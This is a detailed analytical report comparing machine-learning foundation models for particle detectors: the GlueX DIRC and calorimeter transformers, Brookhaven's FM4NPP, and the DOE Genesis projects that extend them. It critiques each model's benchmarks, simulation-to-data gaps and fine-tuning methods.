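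Using the geometrical method for the DIRC, Ali and colleagues found a separation of 3.4 standard deviations at 3.5 GeV/c in simulation but 3.0 in recorded data. If the scores follow bell curves, this drop doubles the share of pairs in the wrong order, from about 0.8% to 1.7%. Pretraining removed only about a quarter of the errors, so a gap this large between simulation and data could easily outweigh its benefit.

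The gap may be wider for the tracks in the 2026 study, which typically have about 50 photons. *Status and Performance of the DIRC* (Stevens, 2025) gives 15 to 30 for real tracks, and Stevens suspects that the simulation treats the mirrors too favourably. With 50 photons and the shared error of 1.2 milliradians that Ali and colleagues found in simulation, I roughly calculate an error per track of 1.6 milliradians. With 20 photons and the shared error of 1.6 milliradians they found in recorded data, the error per track rises to about 2.3 milliradians. At 5 GeV/c, this larger error would lower the AUC from about 0.97 to 0.90.

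A simulation of a DIRC can be very accurate when physicists know the state of the equipment. *The PANDA Barrel DIRC* (2025) reports beam tests at CERN of a prototype for PANDA, a planned experiment in Germany. The prototype separated pions from protons at 7 GeV/c almost exactly as well as the simulation predicted. This separation is about as hard as separating pions from kaons at 3.5 GeV/c.

At GlueX, physicists check the simulation with kaons from phi mesons and pions from rho mesons, which they can identify without the DIRC. *The GlueX DIRC Program* (2020) describes how they did this during the first ten days of tests, in February 2019, when only half the detector was working. To correct mismatches, Ali and colleagues adjusted the angles separately for each light sensor and allowed for the different speeds of different colours of light in the bars. After that, the error for a single photon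 was the same in recorded and simulated data.

Physicists could use the same particles with a learned model in several ways. They could scale their results by the share of kaons from phi decays that the model identifies, or remove photons from the simulated tracks until the photon counts match those in recorded tracks and then retrain the model. They could also fine-tune the model on the recorded pions and kaons. Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens propose training directly on such samples, which would avoid the simulation's errors, but any pions among the supposed kaons would be mislabelled in the training data.

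The recorded samples will also contain few kaons at 6 GeV/c or more, where the model most needs checking. A phi that takes nearly all the energy of a 9 GeV photon decays into kaons with momenta between roughly 3.3 and 5.6 GeV/c. Physicists would need other reactions to test the top of the range.

The detector also changes over time. Stevens describes improvements to the glass that protects the DIRC's mirrors from the water, so a model fine-tuned on 2020 data may need adjusting for 2025.

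Nobody seems to have published a test of these models on recorded GlueX data. In September 2025, Stevens, who works on the DIRC and co-wrote both GlueX studies, described the group's machine learning for the detector as a proof of principle with simulated single particles. The 2026 study used the same simulated tracks. GlueX does have recorded data, which it collected with the DIRC in 2020, 2023 and 2025.

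It is unclear whether Phase I will change this. William & Mary (2026) says only that the team will use "data from the GlueX experiment". That sounds like recorded collisions, but Fanelli and colleagues describe analysing "GlueX DIRC data" when all their data came from Geant4 simulations. The team could sensibly use both, pretraining on recorded events and getting most of the labels from simulated tracks. Even if it trains only on simulation, the team could run the finished model on the pions from rho decays and kaons from phi decays that GlueX has already collected, and compare its results with those of the geometrical method.

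## Extending the approach to calorimeters

The two models described so far work on Cherenkov light. A model that uses data from all of GlueX's detectors would also have to handle calorimeters, which measure energy. Cardona-Giraldo, Fanelli and colleagues adapted the design to a calorimeter in *Generalizable Foundation Models for Calorimetry via Mixtures-of-Experts and Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning*. Their model generates showers quickly and fairly accurately, and it can learn a new material from as few as 1,000 examples. But it only simulates showers, and the calorimeter it simulates belongs to neither GlueX nor the Electron-Ion Collider.

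The paper's author list also gives clues about who may be involved in the Genesis project. One co-author, Benjamin Nachman, works at SLAC, the partner laboratory that isn't part of AID2E. Two others work at RNET Technologies, an Ohio company, and a DOE small-business grant supported the research. Since a Phase II team must include a company, RNET would be an obvious candidate.

### Showers and why they are slow to simulate

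When a high-energy photon enters a dense material such as tungsten, it soon turns into an electron and a positron. These give off new photons as they pass close to atomic nuclei, the new photons turn into more pairs, and so on. Physicists call this cascade a shower. In the simplest model, the number of particles doubles at each step and the energy of each halves, so after 12 steps a 50 GeV photon has become 4,096 particles of about 12 MeV each. Soon after, the electrons lose most of their energy by knocking other electrons out of atoms, and the shower dies out.

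Many calorimeters alternate layers of a dense absorber with thin sensors. Most of the energy ends up in the absorber, where nothing records it. *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes four such calorimeters whose sensors register only about 3% of the energy a shower deposits. Any detailed simulation must therefore include the absorber, even though it produces no data.

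Geant4 follows all these particles through the layers in small steps. It needs about 4.1 seconds on a CPU to simulate one photon shower of 10 to 100 GeV, according to Birk, Gaede and colleagues (2025) in *OmniJet-α_C*. At that rate, a dataset of 950,000 showers would take one CPU 45 days. Pions, kaons and protons produce hadronic showers, which also involve collisions with atomic nuclei and vary more from one to the next. Buss and colleagues say hadronic showers account for most of the computation needed for simulation, but neither their model nor the one from Fanelli's group covers them.

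### A shower as a sequence of hits

Cardona-Giraldo and colleagues simulated the calorimeter of the International Large Detector, a design for a possible electron-positron collider. The calorimeter has 30 layers of tungsten, 20 of them 2.1 millimetres thick and 10 twice as thick, with silicon sensors between them. The group also simulated versions with tantalum or lead instead of tungsten. For each material, it simulated showers from photons and electrons of 10 to 100 GeV, with about 950,000 showers for each combination of material and particle, including 760,000 for training.

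A grid of 30 × 30 × 30 cells covers the detector, and the group stores only the cells that received energy. For photons in tungsten, that is about 930 of the 27,000 cells on average and never more than 1,700. A track in the GlueX DIRC has about 50 hits, so an average shower needs nearly 350 times as many attention scores.

Each hit consists of a cell number and an energy, instead of the pixel and time used in the DIRC models. The group divides energies up to 35 MeV into 25,000 bins, each 1.4 keV wide. Cells and energies again have separate vocabularies, with 52,000 entries in total. In the cross-attention layer, the queries now come from the energies, and the keys and values come from the cells.

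Given the energy of the incoming particle, the model generates hits in order of decreasing energy. As in the DIRC models, separate output layers predict the two halves of each hit, so the halves can be mismatched. This is probably less of a problem here, because each energy in a sorted list of 930 is usually just below the previous one, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

Sequence prediction also makes more physical sense for showers than for Cherenkov photons. If a photon travels unusually far before it converts, the whole shower moves deeper, so the first few hits contain information about the rest. But the model includes no check that the energies it generates add up to a sensible total, which the group leaves to future work.

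Showers vary widely in length, so the group also changed how the model represents a hit's position in the sequence. The DIRC models learned a separate set of numbers for each position, which limits the sequence length. The calorimeter model rotates half of each query and key by angles that grow with the hit's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two hits are in the sequence. The group runs the model with 32-bit numbers because rounding errors at 16 bits produced too many showers of certain lengths.

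### One expert for each particle and material

The model combines its experts using the same formula as the DIRC models, but it has exactly one expert for each pair of particle and material. With two particles and three materials, there are six experts. The user specifies the pair, so the router is a lookup table that needs no training. All six pairs share the original attention layers.

Pretraining covered two of the pairs, photons in tungsten and photons in tantalum. To add photons in lead, the group froze the whole model and trained one new expert, starting from a copy of the tantalum expert. Starting from random weights gave a similar result but took longer.

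This avoids a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning every weight on lead might have made the model worse at tungsten, because both materials would use the weights that changed. With a separate expert, a tungsten shower passes through the same weights as before, so the model can't get worse at it. Keeping a copy of the old model would also work, and for a model this small the copy would take up little disk space. The experts become more useful when the shared part is very large, or when physicists want dozens of variants.

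Electrons were harder to add because they start to shower immediately, whereas photons usually travel some distance first. This changes the relation between the start of the sequence and the first hits, so the group also adjusted the attention layers and gave electrons their own output layers.

### Counting the trained weights

Methods that adapt a model by training only a small share of its weights are known as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. For the attention layers, the group used one called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps the original matrix of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thinner matrices, B and A:

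output = Wx + BAx

If W has 256 rows and 256 columns, B has 256 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 256 columns. The number r is called the rank. A low rank means few weights to train, but also limits the changes that LoRA can make. The model is 256 numbers wide, which gives these counts:

| Part trained | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix, all weights | 256 × 256 | 65,536 |
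| The same matrix, LoRA at rank 8 | 2 × 256 × 8 | 4,096 |
| The same matrix, LoRA at rank 128 | 2 × 256 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Electron output layers | (27,000 + 25,000) × 256 | 13.3 million |

The group chose rank 128, at which LoRA trains as many weights as retraining the matrix would. The new electron output layers add another 13.3 million, the same number as in the original photon output layers. So adding electrons is "parameter-efficient" mainly in the sense that the old weights stay the same. The group notes that using LoRA at rank 128 for the output layers worked about as well as training new ones. By the same arithmetic, LoRA would have needed 6.7 million weights there, about half as many.

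Adding a new material requires few additional weights. If an expert's hidden layer is four times as wide as the model, a common choice, the expert has 2 × 256 × 1,024 weights, or about 524,000, in each layer that contains experts.

### How well the model adapts

The group compared generated showers with Geant4 on six distributions: energy per cell, total energy, number of hits, average depth, energy in each layer and spread around the centre. For photons in tungsten and tantalum, the two agree well except in the rare cases at the edges of the distributions. They also agree when every photon has 50 GeV, a stricter test because errors at different energies can't cancel.

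For photons in lead, the group trained the new expert on 1,000 showers, 10,000 showers and the full set, repeating the smaller runs five times with different samples. Even with 1,000 showers, the results matched those from the full set within the uncertainties. At Geant4's speed for tungsten, simulating 1,000 showers would take just over an hour, compared with 36 days for the full set.

I think this result is promising but weaker than it looks. The uncertainty bands cover three standard deviations and include the variation between the five runs, so a method with erratic results gets wider bands and passes more easily. The group gives no overall fidelity score, and it didn't train a classifier on the generated showers, although it did for the GlueX DIRC. Most importantly, it doesn't report how well a model trained from random weights would do with the same 1,000 showers.

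Two studies of other shower generators did make that comparison, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one distribution must move to match another. Gaede, Kasieczka and Valente (2025), in *Cross-Geometry Transfer Learning in Fast Electromagnetic Shower Simulation*, pretrained a model on photons in one calorimeter and fine-tuned it on electrons in another. With 100 showers for fine-tuning, pretraining halved the distance from Geant4. With 1,000 it reduced the distance by only 13%, and with 100,000 it made no clear difference. Buss and colleagues pretrained on several calorimeters, which reduced the distance five- to eightfold at 1,000 showers. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the model and the pretraining data, so Fanelli's group needs to measure it for its own model.

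The model needed more data for electron showers in tungsten than it did for lead. With 10,000 showers, it still got the average depth and the number of hits somewhat wrong, but with 50,000 it matched Geant4 closely.

The group then tried to combine the two kinds of extension. It froze the electron additions and trained only a new expert for electrons in tantalum and another for electrons in lead. Both versions put the showers at the wrong depth, and more data didn't help. The group corrected this by hand after generation, moving the most energetic hit deeper for tantalum and the three most energetic hits deeper for lead.

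The group calls this a calibration step, but it is also evidence against the modular design. If the parts were independent, an electron module trained in tungsten would work with any material expert. The group's explanation is that the frozen layers still mostly describe photons, and that LoRA learned a correction specific to tungsten. Switching to lead is also a big change, because a lead layer of the same thickness is only about 60% as effective at producing a shower, so showers reach much deeper.

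LoRA may be part of the problem. Gaede and colleagues tested it at rank 106 on their own model, and it did slightly worse than training from random weights when averaged over all sample sizes. They found that some layers needed changes of rank above 200. Training only the biases, the constants a network adds at each layer, came within about 5% of full fine-tuning while changing 17% of the weights. Fanelli's group could easily try bias-only training on electrons.

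### Speed

The model generates a shower in 10.5 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, which the group reports is 392 times faster than Geant4 on a CPU. If running an A100 costs as much as running 50 CPUs, the model reduces the cost per shower only about eightfold.

Most of the speed comes from standard techniques for language models, mainly storing the keys and values of earlier hits. This lets the model process 930 items for a shower of 930 hits, instead of the roughly 430,000 it would process if it went through the whole sequence again for every new hit. The same techniques could probably make the group's hpDIRC model much faster, since it took about 20 milliseconds for a track with far fewer hits.

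Other types of generator are at least competitive on speed. L2LFlows, a normalizing flow, takes 3.2 milliseconds. CaloClouds II starts from random points and gradually moves them into the shape of a shower. The group gives its time as 6.1 milliseconds, but the paper the group cites, by Birk and colleagues, gives 16.

### Learned tokens in OmniJet-αC

Birk and colleagues' OmniJet-αC is the model most similar to the group's calorimeter model. It also generates a shower one hit at a time, but it first compresses each hit into a single token. A separate network learns a codebook of 65,536 typical hits, each with a position and energy, and replaces every real hit with the nearest entry. A transformer then learns to predict the next entry in the sequence.

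This approach keeps each hit's position and energy together, so the model can't mismatch them. It also keeps the vocabulary small without a fixed grid, but it loses precision. Compression blurs the depth of a hit by about 0.4 layers and its energy by about 0.07 MeV, which is 50 times the width of the group's energy bins. If the depth errors follow a bell curve, about a fifth of hits end up in the wrong layer. The blurring is worst for rare hits, such as the most energetic ones and those at the edge of the shower.

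OmniJet-αC also can't generate a shower of a chosen energy, which physicists would need to simulate a particular collision. It takes about 3 seconds per shower, hardly faster than Geant4, but Birk and colleagues weren't trying to make it fast. They reused the design of a model for jets but trained it from random weights, so their paper, like the group's work on the GlueX DIRC, isn't evidence that transferring weights works.

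### A learned router in ExpertSim

*ExpertSim* (Będkowski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) uses experts quite differently, making each one a complete image generator. It simulates the Zero Degree Calorimeter, the part of CERN's ALICE experiment that catches the protons and neutrons left over when heavy nuclei collide. The calorimeter's responses fall roughly into three groups: faint and spread out, medium, and bright and concentrated. ExpertSim has three generators, and a router learns to choose one from the incoming particle's properties, such as its energy, charge and direction.

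ExpertSim came closer to the standard simulation than the best single generator did, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.59 instead of 2.07 for protons and 1.34 instead of 1.89 for neutrons. Two runs of the standard simulation differ by 0.47 for protons and 0.34 for neutrons, so ExpertSim could still improve considerably. It was about 36 times faster than the standard simulation when both ran on the same CPU, which is a fairer comparison than running one on a CPU and the other on a graphics processor.

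A learned router can find a useful division that nobody has labelled, but it seems delicate. With two, four or five experts, the proton results were worse than the best single generator's. Będkowski and colleagues also had to reward the router for sending bright and faint responses to different experts, and without that reward the distances rose to 6.80 and 8.01. The experts still overlap a great deal. For protons, their average brightnesses are 119, 53 and 70, with standard deviations of 200 or more.

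Fixed routing is more predictable, and it lets the group add an expert without affecting the others. Adding a fourth expert to ExpertSim would change how its router divides the data. The router also wouldn't help with pretraining on unlabelled collisions, because its inputs include the particle's mass.

### From one detector to several

Fanelli's group has now used essentially one design on three detectors, but always with separate weights and data from one detector at a time. For the calorimeter, it has tested the model only for simulation, not for measuring a particle's energy or identifying the particle. The training data also don't closely resemble GlueX's. Nearly all particles at GlueX have less than 10 GeV, the lowest energy in the training set, and many are pions and protons, which the model has never seen. GlueX should be easier in one way, since its calorimeters have much larger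 cells and a shower would produce far fewer hits.

The team could add a calorimeter to a DIRC model the way it added electrons, with new vocabularies, LoRA and a new expert. The model's performance on the DIRC alone would not change. But a joint model is supposed to learn how hits in one detector relate to hits in another, and it would do so mostly in the attention layers. If the team froze those layers after training on DIRC hits alone, the small additions would have to learn all the relationships between detectors. Such additions already fell short in adapting a model from electrons in tungsten to electrons in lead, a much smaller change.

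The team would probably do better to pretrain on several detectors from the beginning and save the extra experts for later changes to the equipment. For example, it could handle the new crystals in GlueX's forward calorimeter by training a model on the older data and then adding an expert and a new set of cell numbers.

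## Brookhaven's FM4NPP and the Genesis projects that extend it

All of Fanelli's models so far work on one particle at a time. Brookhaven's FM4NPP takes in the signals from a whole collision and learns which belong together. It is the main alternative to Fanelli's design, and in July DOE selected two other projects to extend it. Brookhaven is a partner in both, as well as in Fanelli's project.

### A collision as a cloud of points

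Brookhaven built FM4NPP for sPHENIX, a detector that began operating in 2023 at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, whose tunnel the Electron-Ion Collider will take over. The model uses data from only one part of sPHENIX, the time projection chamber (TPC), which produces more than 85% of the experiment's data. A TPC is a large cylinder of gas. A charged particle knocks electrons loose along its path, and an electric field pulls them to sensors at the ends. The sensors record where the electrons arrive, and the drift time gives the distance they travelled, which together give the particle's path in three dimensions. The sPHENIX chamber has 48 layers of sensors, between 30 and 78 centimetres from the beam.

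Conventional software first groups neighbouring hits into spacepoints, each with a position and an energy. FM4NPP takes these spacepoints as input, rather than the raw hits. A single collision between two protons can leave from a few hundred to tens of thousands of spacepoints, on up to about 100 tracks.

The Brookhaven group chose three tasks for the model. Track finding sorts the spacepoints into tracks. Particle identification labels each spacepoint as coming from a pion, kaon, proton, electron or something else. Noise tagging picks out the spacepoints left by particles with momenta below 60 MeV/c. In the detector's 1.4-tesla field, such a particle moves in a circle with a radius of at most about 14 centimetres, so one that came from the collision itself would get no more than 29 centimetres from the beam, just short of the chamber. The low-momentum particles that the chamber does detect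 are mostly electrons that other particles knocked out of the detector material.

### Putting the points in order

Fanelli's group could sequence the photons in a DIRC by arrival time, but a cloud of spacepoints has no such order. Sorting the points by distance from the beam would follow the particles outwards but break up their tracks. With 20 tracks in an event, two consecutive points on the same track would end up about 20 places apart. A curve that winds through the chamber, always moving to a nearby point, would keep jumping from one track to another.

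*FM4NPP* uses a compromise called a hierarchical raster scan. It divides the chamber into six shells and each shell into 8 × 8 boxes, 384 in all. The sequence goes through the boxes from the innermost shell outwards, and lists the points in each box by distance from the beam. The points in a short piece of track therefore usually stay together, and the sequence as a whole still moves outwards.

These sequences are long for a transformer. An event with 10,000 points would need 100 million attention scores in each layer. FM4NPP instead uses Mamba, a type of network that goes through the sequence once and keeps a running summary. At each point it updates the summary h by

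h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t describes the current point, and the network calculates A_t and B_t from that point. To take a one-number example, suppose the summary is 2.0 and the new point has the value 5.0. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the new summary is 2.3. With A = 1 and B = 0 it stays at 2.0, which is how the network can ignore a noisy point.

Processing 10,000 points takes only 10,000 updates. But the summary has a fixed size and has to hold everything useful about all the tracks so far, whereas a transformer can look up any earlier point directly.

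### Predicting points farther out

Training FM4NPP to predict the next spacepoint, as a language model predicts the next word, would teach it the wrong thing, because it would have to predict a jump unrelated to physics whenever the sequence reached the end of a box.

Instead, for each point, the model predicts the positions of the ten nearest points that are farther from the beam. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Particles mostly fly outwards, so many of those ten points continue the same track, and the model can predict them well only if it has learned how tracks curve. The task needs no labels, so the group could in principle use recorded collisions too.

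Only points farther out count, because the model could otherwise copy the answer from points it had already processed. The group says this solves the problem only partially. This is probably because the sequence completes one box before starting the next, so a point's outer neighbour in an adjacent box may already have been processed.

This choice of task matters in two ways for comparison with Fanelli's plan. FM4NPP receives the energy of each point but never has to predict it, although energy is the main thing that distinguishes a kaon from a pion in a TPC. It also predicts positions rather than the probabilities of different hits, so it can't generate artificial collisions. It therefore lacks fast simulation, one of the jobs William & Mary wants its model to do.

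### Bigger models and more data

The group trained six versions, with between 340,000 and 188 million weights, on more than 11 million simulated proton-proton collisions. The prediction error fell as the models got larger, following a power law like those researchers have found for language models, until it levelled off at the largest version.

Lack of data may explain this. The group also trained a version with 5.3 million weights on between 1% and 100% of the collisions, and its error was still falling at 100%. A model 35 times larger could probably use even more data. Osborn (2026) raises the same possibility, as a question, in an updated talk on the project, *Foundation Models for Nuclear and Particle Physics*.

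Training was fairly cheap. The largest version took 64 A100 graphics processors 72 hours, or about 4,600 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $9,200, less than 2% of the smallest Phase I award. In an earlier version of the talk, *Foundation Models for Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Osborn (2025) said the whole study used over 10,000 processor-hours. Fanelli's team could therefore afford a model of this size even if DOE gave it little computing time, but it would have less room for failed attempts or for a model ten times as large.

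### Results with a frozen backbone

For each task, the group froze the largest version and trained a small adapter on labelled collisions. The track-finding adapter has 2.4 million weights, and the others have 0.7 million each.

The track-finding adapter starts with a fixed number of candidate tracks. For each point and candidate, it multiplies the probability that the point belongs to the candidate by the probability that the candidate is a real track. It then assigns the point to the candidate with the highest product. For example, a point might belong to one candidate with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.6. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 of being real, the products are 0.45 and 0.57, so the adapter assigns the point to the second candidate.

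A reported track counts as correct only if more than half of its points come from one true track and it contains more than half of that track's points. If a true track has 40 points, a reported track with 30 of those points and five others passes. A reported track with only 18 of the 40 fails, even if it contains no other points.

The table compares FM4NPP with two alternatives, the same adapters trained directly on the spacepoints and a strong specialised network for each task. The specialised network for track finding is Exa.TrkX, which passes information along links between nearby points. For the other tasks it is OneFormer3D, a general program for labelling three-dimensional scenes.

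| Measure | FM4NPP | Specialised network | Adapter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tracks found | 96.1% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| Reported tracks that are correct | 93.1% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Points with the right particle label | 90.4% | 77.0% | 66.3% |
| Points with the right noise label | 97.1% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Track finding is the most convincing result. The comparison is slightly unfair to Exa.TrkX, because with another setting 76.7% of its reported tracks are correct and it still finds 90.0% of the true ones, but FM4NPP remains well ahead on both measures. FM4NPP also beat sPHENIX's own software on long tracks with more than 1 GeV/c of momentum at right angles to the beam, finding 99.6% of them while that software found 94.6%.

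The identification result is harder to interpret. The same paper's breakdown by particle gives an overall accuracy of 85.5% rather than 90.4%, without explaining the difference. FM4NPP recognises 96% of the points from pions but only 27% of those from kaons, and the other networks recognise at most about 3% of the kaon points. Because kaons are rare, a model can miss most of them and still get a high overall score, but it would be of little use to a GlueX physicist looking for strange mesons.

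The gain in noise tagging is also smaller than it looks from the accuracy. About 11% of the points are noise, so labelling every point as signal would be right about 89% of the time. In the detailed breakdown, FM4NPP finds 84% of the noise points and OneFormer3D finds 91%, though with slightly more false alarms.

Still, the backbone helps here, since the adapter alone finds only 25% of the noise. Giroux and Fanelli suggested that pretraining didn't help their noise filter because it had taught the model global patterns rather than local ones. FM4NPP gives that explanation some support, because its pretraining task is local. However, the two kinds of noise are very different. The hpDIRC's false hits are scattered at random, while a slow electron leaves a small curl of connected points.

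### Fewer labels

The group also varied the number of labelled collisions for track finding from 100 to 70,000. It measured the results with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether the model correctly put each pair of points on the same track or on different ones. Perfect sorting scores 1 and random sorting about 0. With few labels, FM4NPP scored 2.9 times as high as the adapter alone, and with many labels, 1.3 times as high. Larger backbones did better at every number of labels.

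One would expect this pattern if pretraining worked, and Fanelli's group has not yet tested its Cherenkov models this way. But the adapter alone is a weak baseline because it has about 1% as many weights as the backbone. A stricter test would train the whole 188-million-weight network from random weights on the same labelled collisions. That network would probably do badly with 100 collisions, but with 70,000 it might come much closer than the adapter does to the pretrained model's performance.

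The backbone's output gives better evidence that it has learned something general. When the group plotted this output for each point, the points from different tracks were mixed together. After a single linear transformation, learned for track finding, they separated into clear clusters, so the adapter needed only a simple step to extract information that was already present. The separation was weaker for particle identification and weakest for noise tagging, which is consistent with a pretraining task based on predicting where tracks go next.

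### The October 2026 evaluation

Li and colleagues later compared the frozen model with methods that physicists already use. For track finding, they compared it with the standard cellular automaton, which links each spacepoint to close neighbours in the adjacent layers and keeps the links that work in both directions. These links form short pieces of track, which another program then extends.

The two methods performed about equally well on fast particles, whose tracks are nearly straight. FM4NPP found many more of the tracks left by particles with momentum below about 1 GeV/c at right angles to the beam. Slow particles scatter more in the gas and follow tighter curves. The slowest, below about 0.16 GeV/c in this magnetic field, loop inside the chamber without reaching its outer edge. The standard method often reports one particle's loops as several tracks, whereas FM4NPP usually joins them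 correctly.

This helps sPHENIX, where a collision can produce dozens of slow particles. It matters less for GlueX, where most events have only a handful of particles and the main difficulty is with fast kaons.

To identify particles, Li and colleagues used tracks with momenta between 0.8 and 1.2 GeV/c, where pions, kaons and protons lose similar amounts of energy in the gas. The standard method compares each track's energy loss with the average for each kind of particle. The scores measure how well each method separates one kind from the other two.

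| Particle | FM4NPP, AUC | Standard method, AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion | 0.792 | 0.774 | 20.8% and 22.6% |
| Kaon | 0.684 | 0.676 | 31.6% and 32.4% |
| Proton | Above 0.998 | Above 0.998 | Below 0.2% for both |

The gains for pions and kaons are small, and a better version of the standard method might remove them. Li and colleagues score each particle type by dividing how common it is by the distance between the measured energy loss and that type's average. This ranks some tracks in the wrong order. Suppose pions average 1.0, kaons average 1.2, and measurements follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.1. The odds in favor of a pion are then about 400 to 1 for a reading of 0.8 and 7 to 1 for a reading of 1.0, but the formula gives odds of only 2 to 1 at 0.8 and infinite odds at 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so using the bell curve itself should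 improve the standard method.

Li and colleagues nevertheless call the near-tie "a powerful result", because the pretraining task involved only positions. They have a point, since the frozen backbone evidently kept some information about energy that the task didn't directly require. But they also describe the model as doing this without explicit training, which is true only of the backbone, because the adapter learned from labelled pions, kaons and protons.

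Much of the limit on particle identification comes from the chamber, which was designed to measure tracks rather than identify particles. No network can recover a difference between particles that the gas did not record. Li and colleagues suggest adding energy loss to the pretraining task. Adding a detector that is good at identification would probably help more, but FM4NPP, like Fanelli's models, has so far worked with a single detector. All its published results come from simulated collisions, so its performance on recorded data is uncertain, as it is for the GlueX DIRC model.

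### The two designs side by side

| | Fanelli's group | FM4NPP |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hits from one particle | Spacepoints from a whole collision |
| Extra information | Momentum and direction for the DIRCs, energy for calorimeters | None |
| Description of a hit | Entries in fixed vocabularies | Continuous position and energy |
| Order of hits | Arrival time, or falling energy in a calorimeter | Box by box, outwards |
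| Network | Transformer | Mamba |
| Pretraining task | Predict the next hit | Predict the ten nearest points farther out |
| Labels for pretraining | Needed | Not needed |
| Experts | One or more per particle type, or per particle and material | None |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning for identification, new experts for new materials | Frozen backbone and one adapter per task |
| Fast simulation | Yes | No |

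Li and colleagues credit Giroux and Fanelli with working directly on a detector's readout, but note that the "inputs are hit sequences already associated with a single track". The criticism is fair because assigning hits to tracks is one of the hardest parts of reconstruction. FM4NPP does this itself, while Fanelli's models rely on other software for it.

But FM4NPP isn't fully independent of the old software either, because it needs a conventional program to turn hits into spacepoints. In the October identification test, Li and colleagues also used tracks that the conventional algorithm had found, and averaged FM4NPP's predictions over the points on each track. That made the comparison fair, but nobody has yet reported how well the model identifies particles on tracks it found itself.

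FM4NPP's pretraining looks like the better choice for large amounts of recorded data because it needs only the points, whereas Fanelli's generator needs each track labeled with the particle that left it. The frozen backbone is also a practical advantage, since physicists could run it once per collision and give the output to every adapter.

The task's weakness is that it needs points in space along a particle's path. A TPC provides these, but a straw in GlueX's central drift chamber gives only a distance from its wire. A photon in the DIRC can land metres from where the particle passed, so asking for the nearest photon "farther out" would make no sense. Predicting the next entry from a vocabulary of pixels works for almost any detector, which is a good reason for Fanelli to keep that method.

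This evidence gives less support for the Mixture of Experts. FM4NPP handles its three tasks without one, and the Brookhaven group cites unstable training and uneven use of the experts as known problems with the design. However, FM4NPP has only processed one type of signal. Experts might become more useful when a model has to process Cherenkov light and drift-chamber hits together.

In principle, a GlueX model could combine the two designs by using Fanelli's vocabularies to describe the hits and learning from whole unlabelled events, as FM4NPP does. It would then have to match each photon to its track, which neither group has tried.

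### The projects that extend it

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads the project most like Fanelli's. Brookhaven National Laboratory lists it as "Multimodal Enhancements to the Foundation Model for Nuclear and Particle Physics (FM4NPP)", led by Ron Soltz. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI focused Genesis Mission* (2026) says the project aims to combine data from complementary particle detectors. This is also Fanelli's main goal, so by next summer there could be two independent attempts to compare.

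MIT leads the other project, under the physicist Gunther Roland, with Iowa State University and Brookhaven as partners. It would extend FM4NPP to silicon trackers and to data from electron colliders.

A third project, at Stony Brook University, has a similar goal. Jan Bernauer and partners at Brookhaven and Argonne will train models on raw data from several nuclear physics experiments, so that physicists don't have to build a new tracking system for each one, according to Sheiffer, writing for the State University of New York. The project may use a model other than FM4NPP, which Sheiffer's description doesn't mention.

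Osborn also lists internal Brookhaven funding for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 to add silicon detectors and calorimeters to FM4NPP, so work on the model can continue even if DOE turns down every Phase II application connected with it. William & Mary has announced no comparable funding for Fanelli's model.

### MIT's nine-month plan

Roland's group published slides of its plan, MIT's *Extending FM4NPP Across Silicon Trackers and Lepton Collider Data*, which give a rare view of what a team in focus area 14A might try to do in Phase I. The slides date from the application period, and the work DOE finally funds may differ from this proposal. The timetable of MIT's *Genesis Preparation Workshop for 13 and 14* (2026) scheduled Roland to speak on FM4NPP on 31 March 2026.

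The group proposed to add data from MVTX, a silicon detector close to the beam in sPHENIX that can locate the start of a track very precisely, and from four experiments that finished long ago. ALEPH, DELPHI and OPAL recorded electron-positron collisions at CERN, and ZEUS recorded collisions between electrons (or positrons) and protons in Germany. The ZEUS data are particularly useful because the collisions resemble those planned for the Electron-Ion Collider.

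| Months | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Convert all the data to a common format, choose the tests and measure how well existing methods do |
| 4–6 | Pretrain a new FM4NPP on the mixed data, add adapters and report the gains at the go/no-go review |
| 7–9 | Study transfer between detectors and types of collision, release the data and models, and write a joint Phase II proposal |

This is a lot of work for two graduate students, a postdoc and a research scientist who will spend only part of their time on it, even with help from Brookhaven. The largest existing FM4NPP took three days to train, so preparing data from five experiments is probably a greater risk to the schedule than training. But the team starts with a working model and a set of tests. Fanelli's team also has working models, but none accepts hits from more than one detector.

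The proposal has four targets for the review:

- Pretraining on mixed data beats pretraining on one type of data in at least one silicon-tracker test and one test involving another facility.
- For selected tasks, a pretrained model needs at least four times fewer labels than a model trained from scratch.
- Adding the new data gives a measurable gain over the current FM4NPP.
- A model pretrained on ZEUS data shows "promising transfer" to tasks designed to resemble those at the Electron-Ion Collider.

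The label target is the best of these. If a model trained from scratch needs 40,000 labelled collisions to reach a certain score, the pretrained model must reach it with 10,000. This is easy to check, and training from scratch is a tougher comparison than the adapter alone. It is also a new test for FM4NPP, since the earlier factor of 2.9 compared scores at the same number of labels and doesn't measure how many labels pretraining saves. The target covers only "selected" tasks, so the team could choose favorable ones after seeing the results, but naming the tasks in advance would prevent this.

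The other targets are much easier to pass. The word "promising" could mean almost anything. And if the team runs five silicon-tracker tests and mixed data has no real effect, so that each result is equally likely to go slightly up or down, there is a 97% chance that at least one goes up. Requiring a minimum improvement would make the first and third targets far more informative.

The plan may already have changed. The funded project's title still mentions electron colliders, but Iowa State University's *Professors Rosati and Dean Awarded DOE Genesis Mission Grant for AI Research* describes only the work on the sPHENIX silicon detector. It also says the project will use data collected from nuclear collisions, which total more than 300 petabytes, about 100 times what GlueX recorded in its first phase. If these data are recorded rather than simulated, FM4NPP could get its first serious test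 outside simulation.

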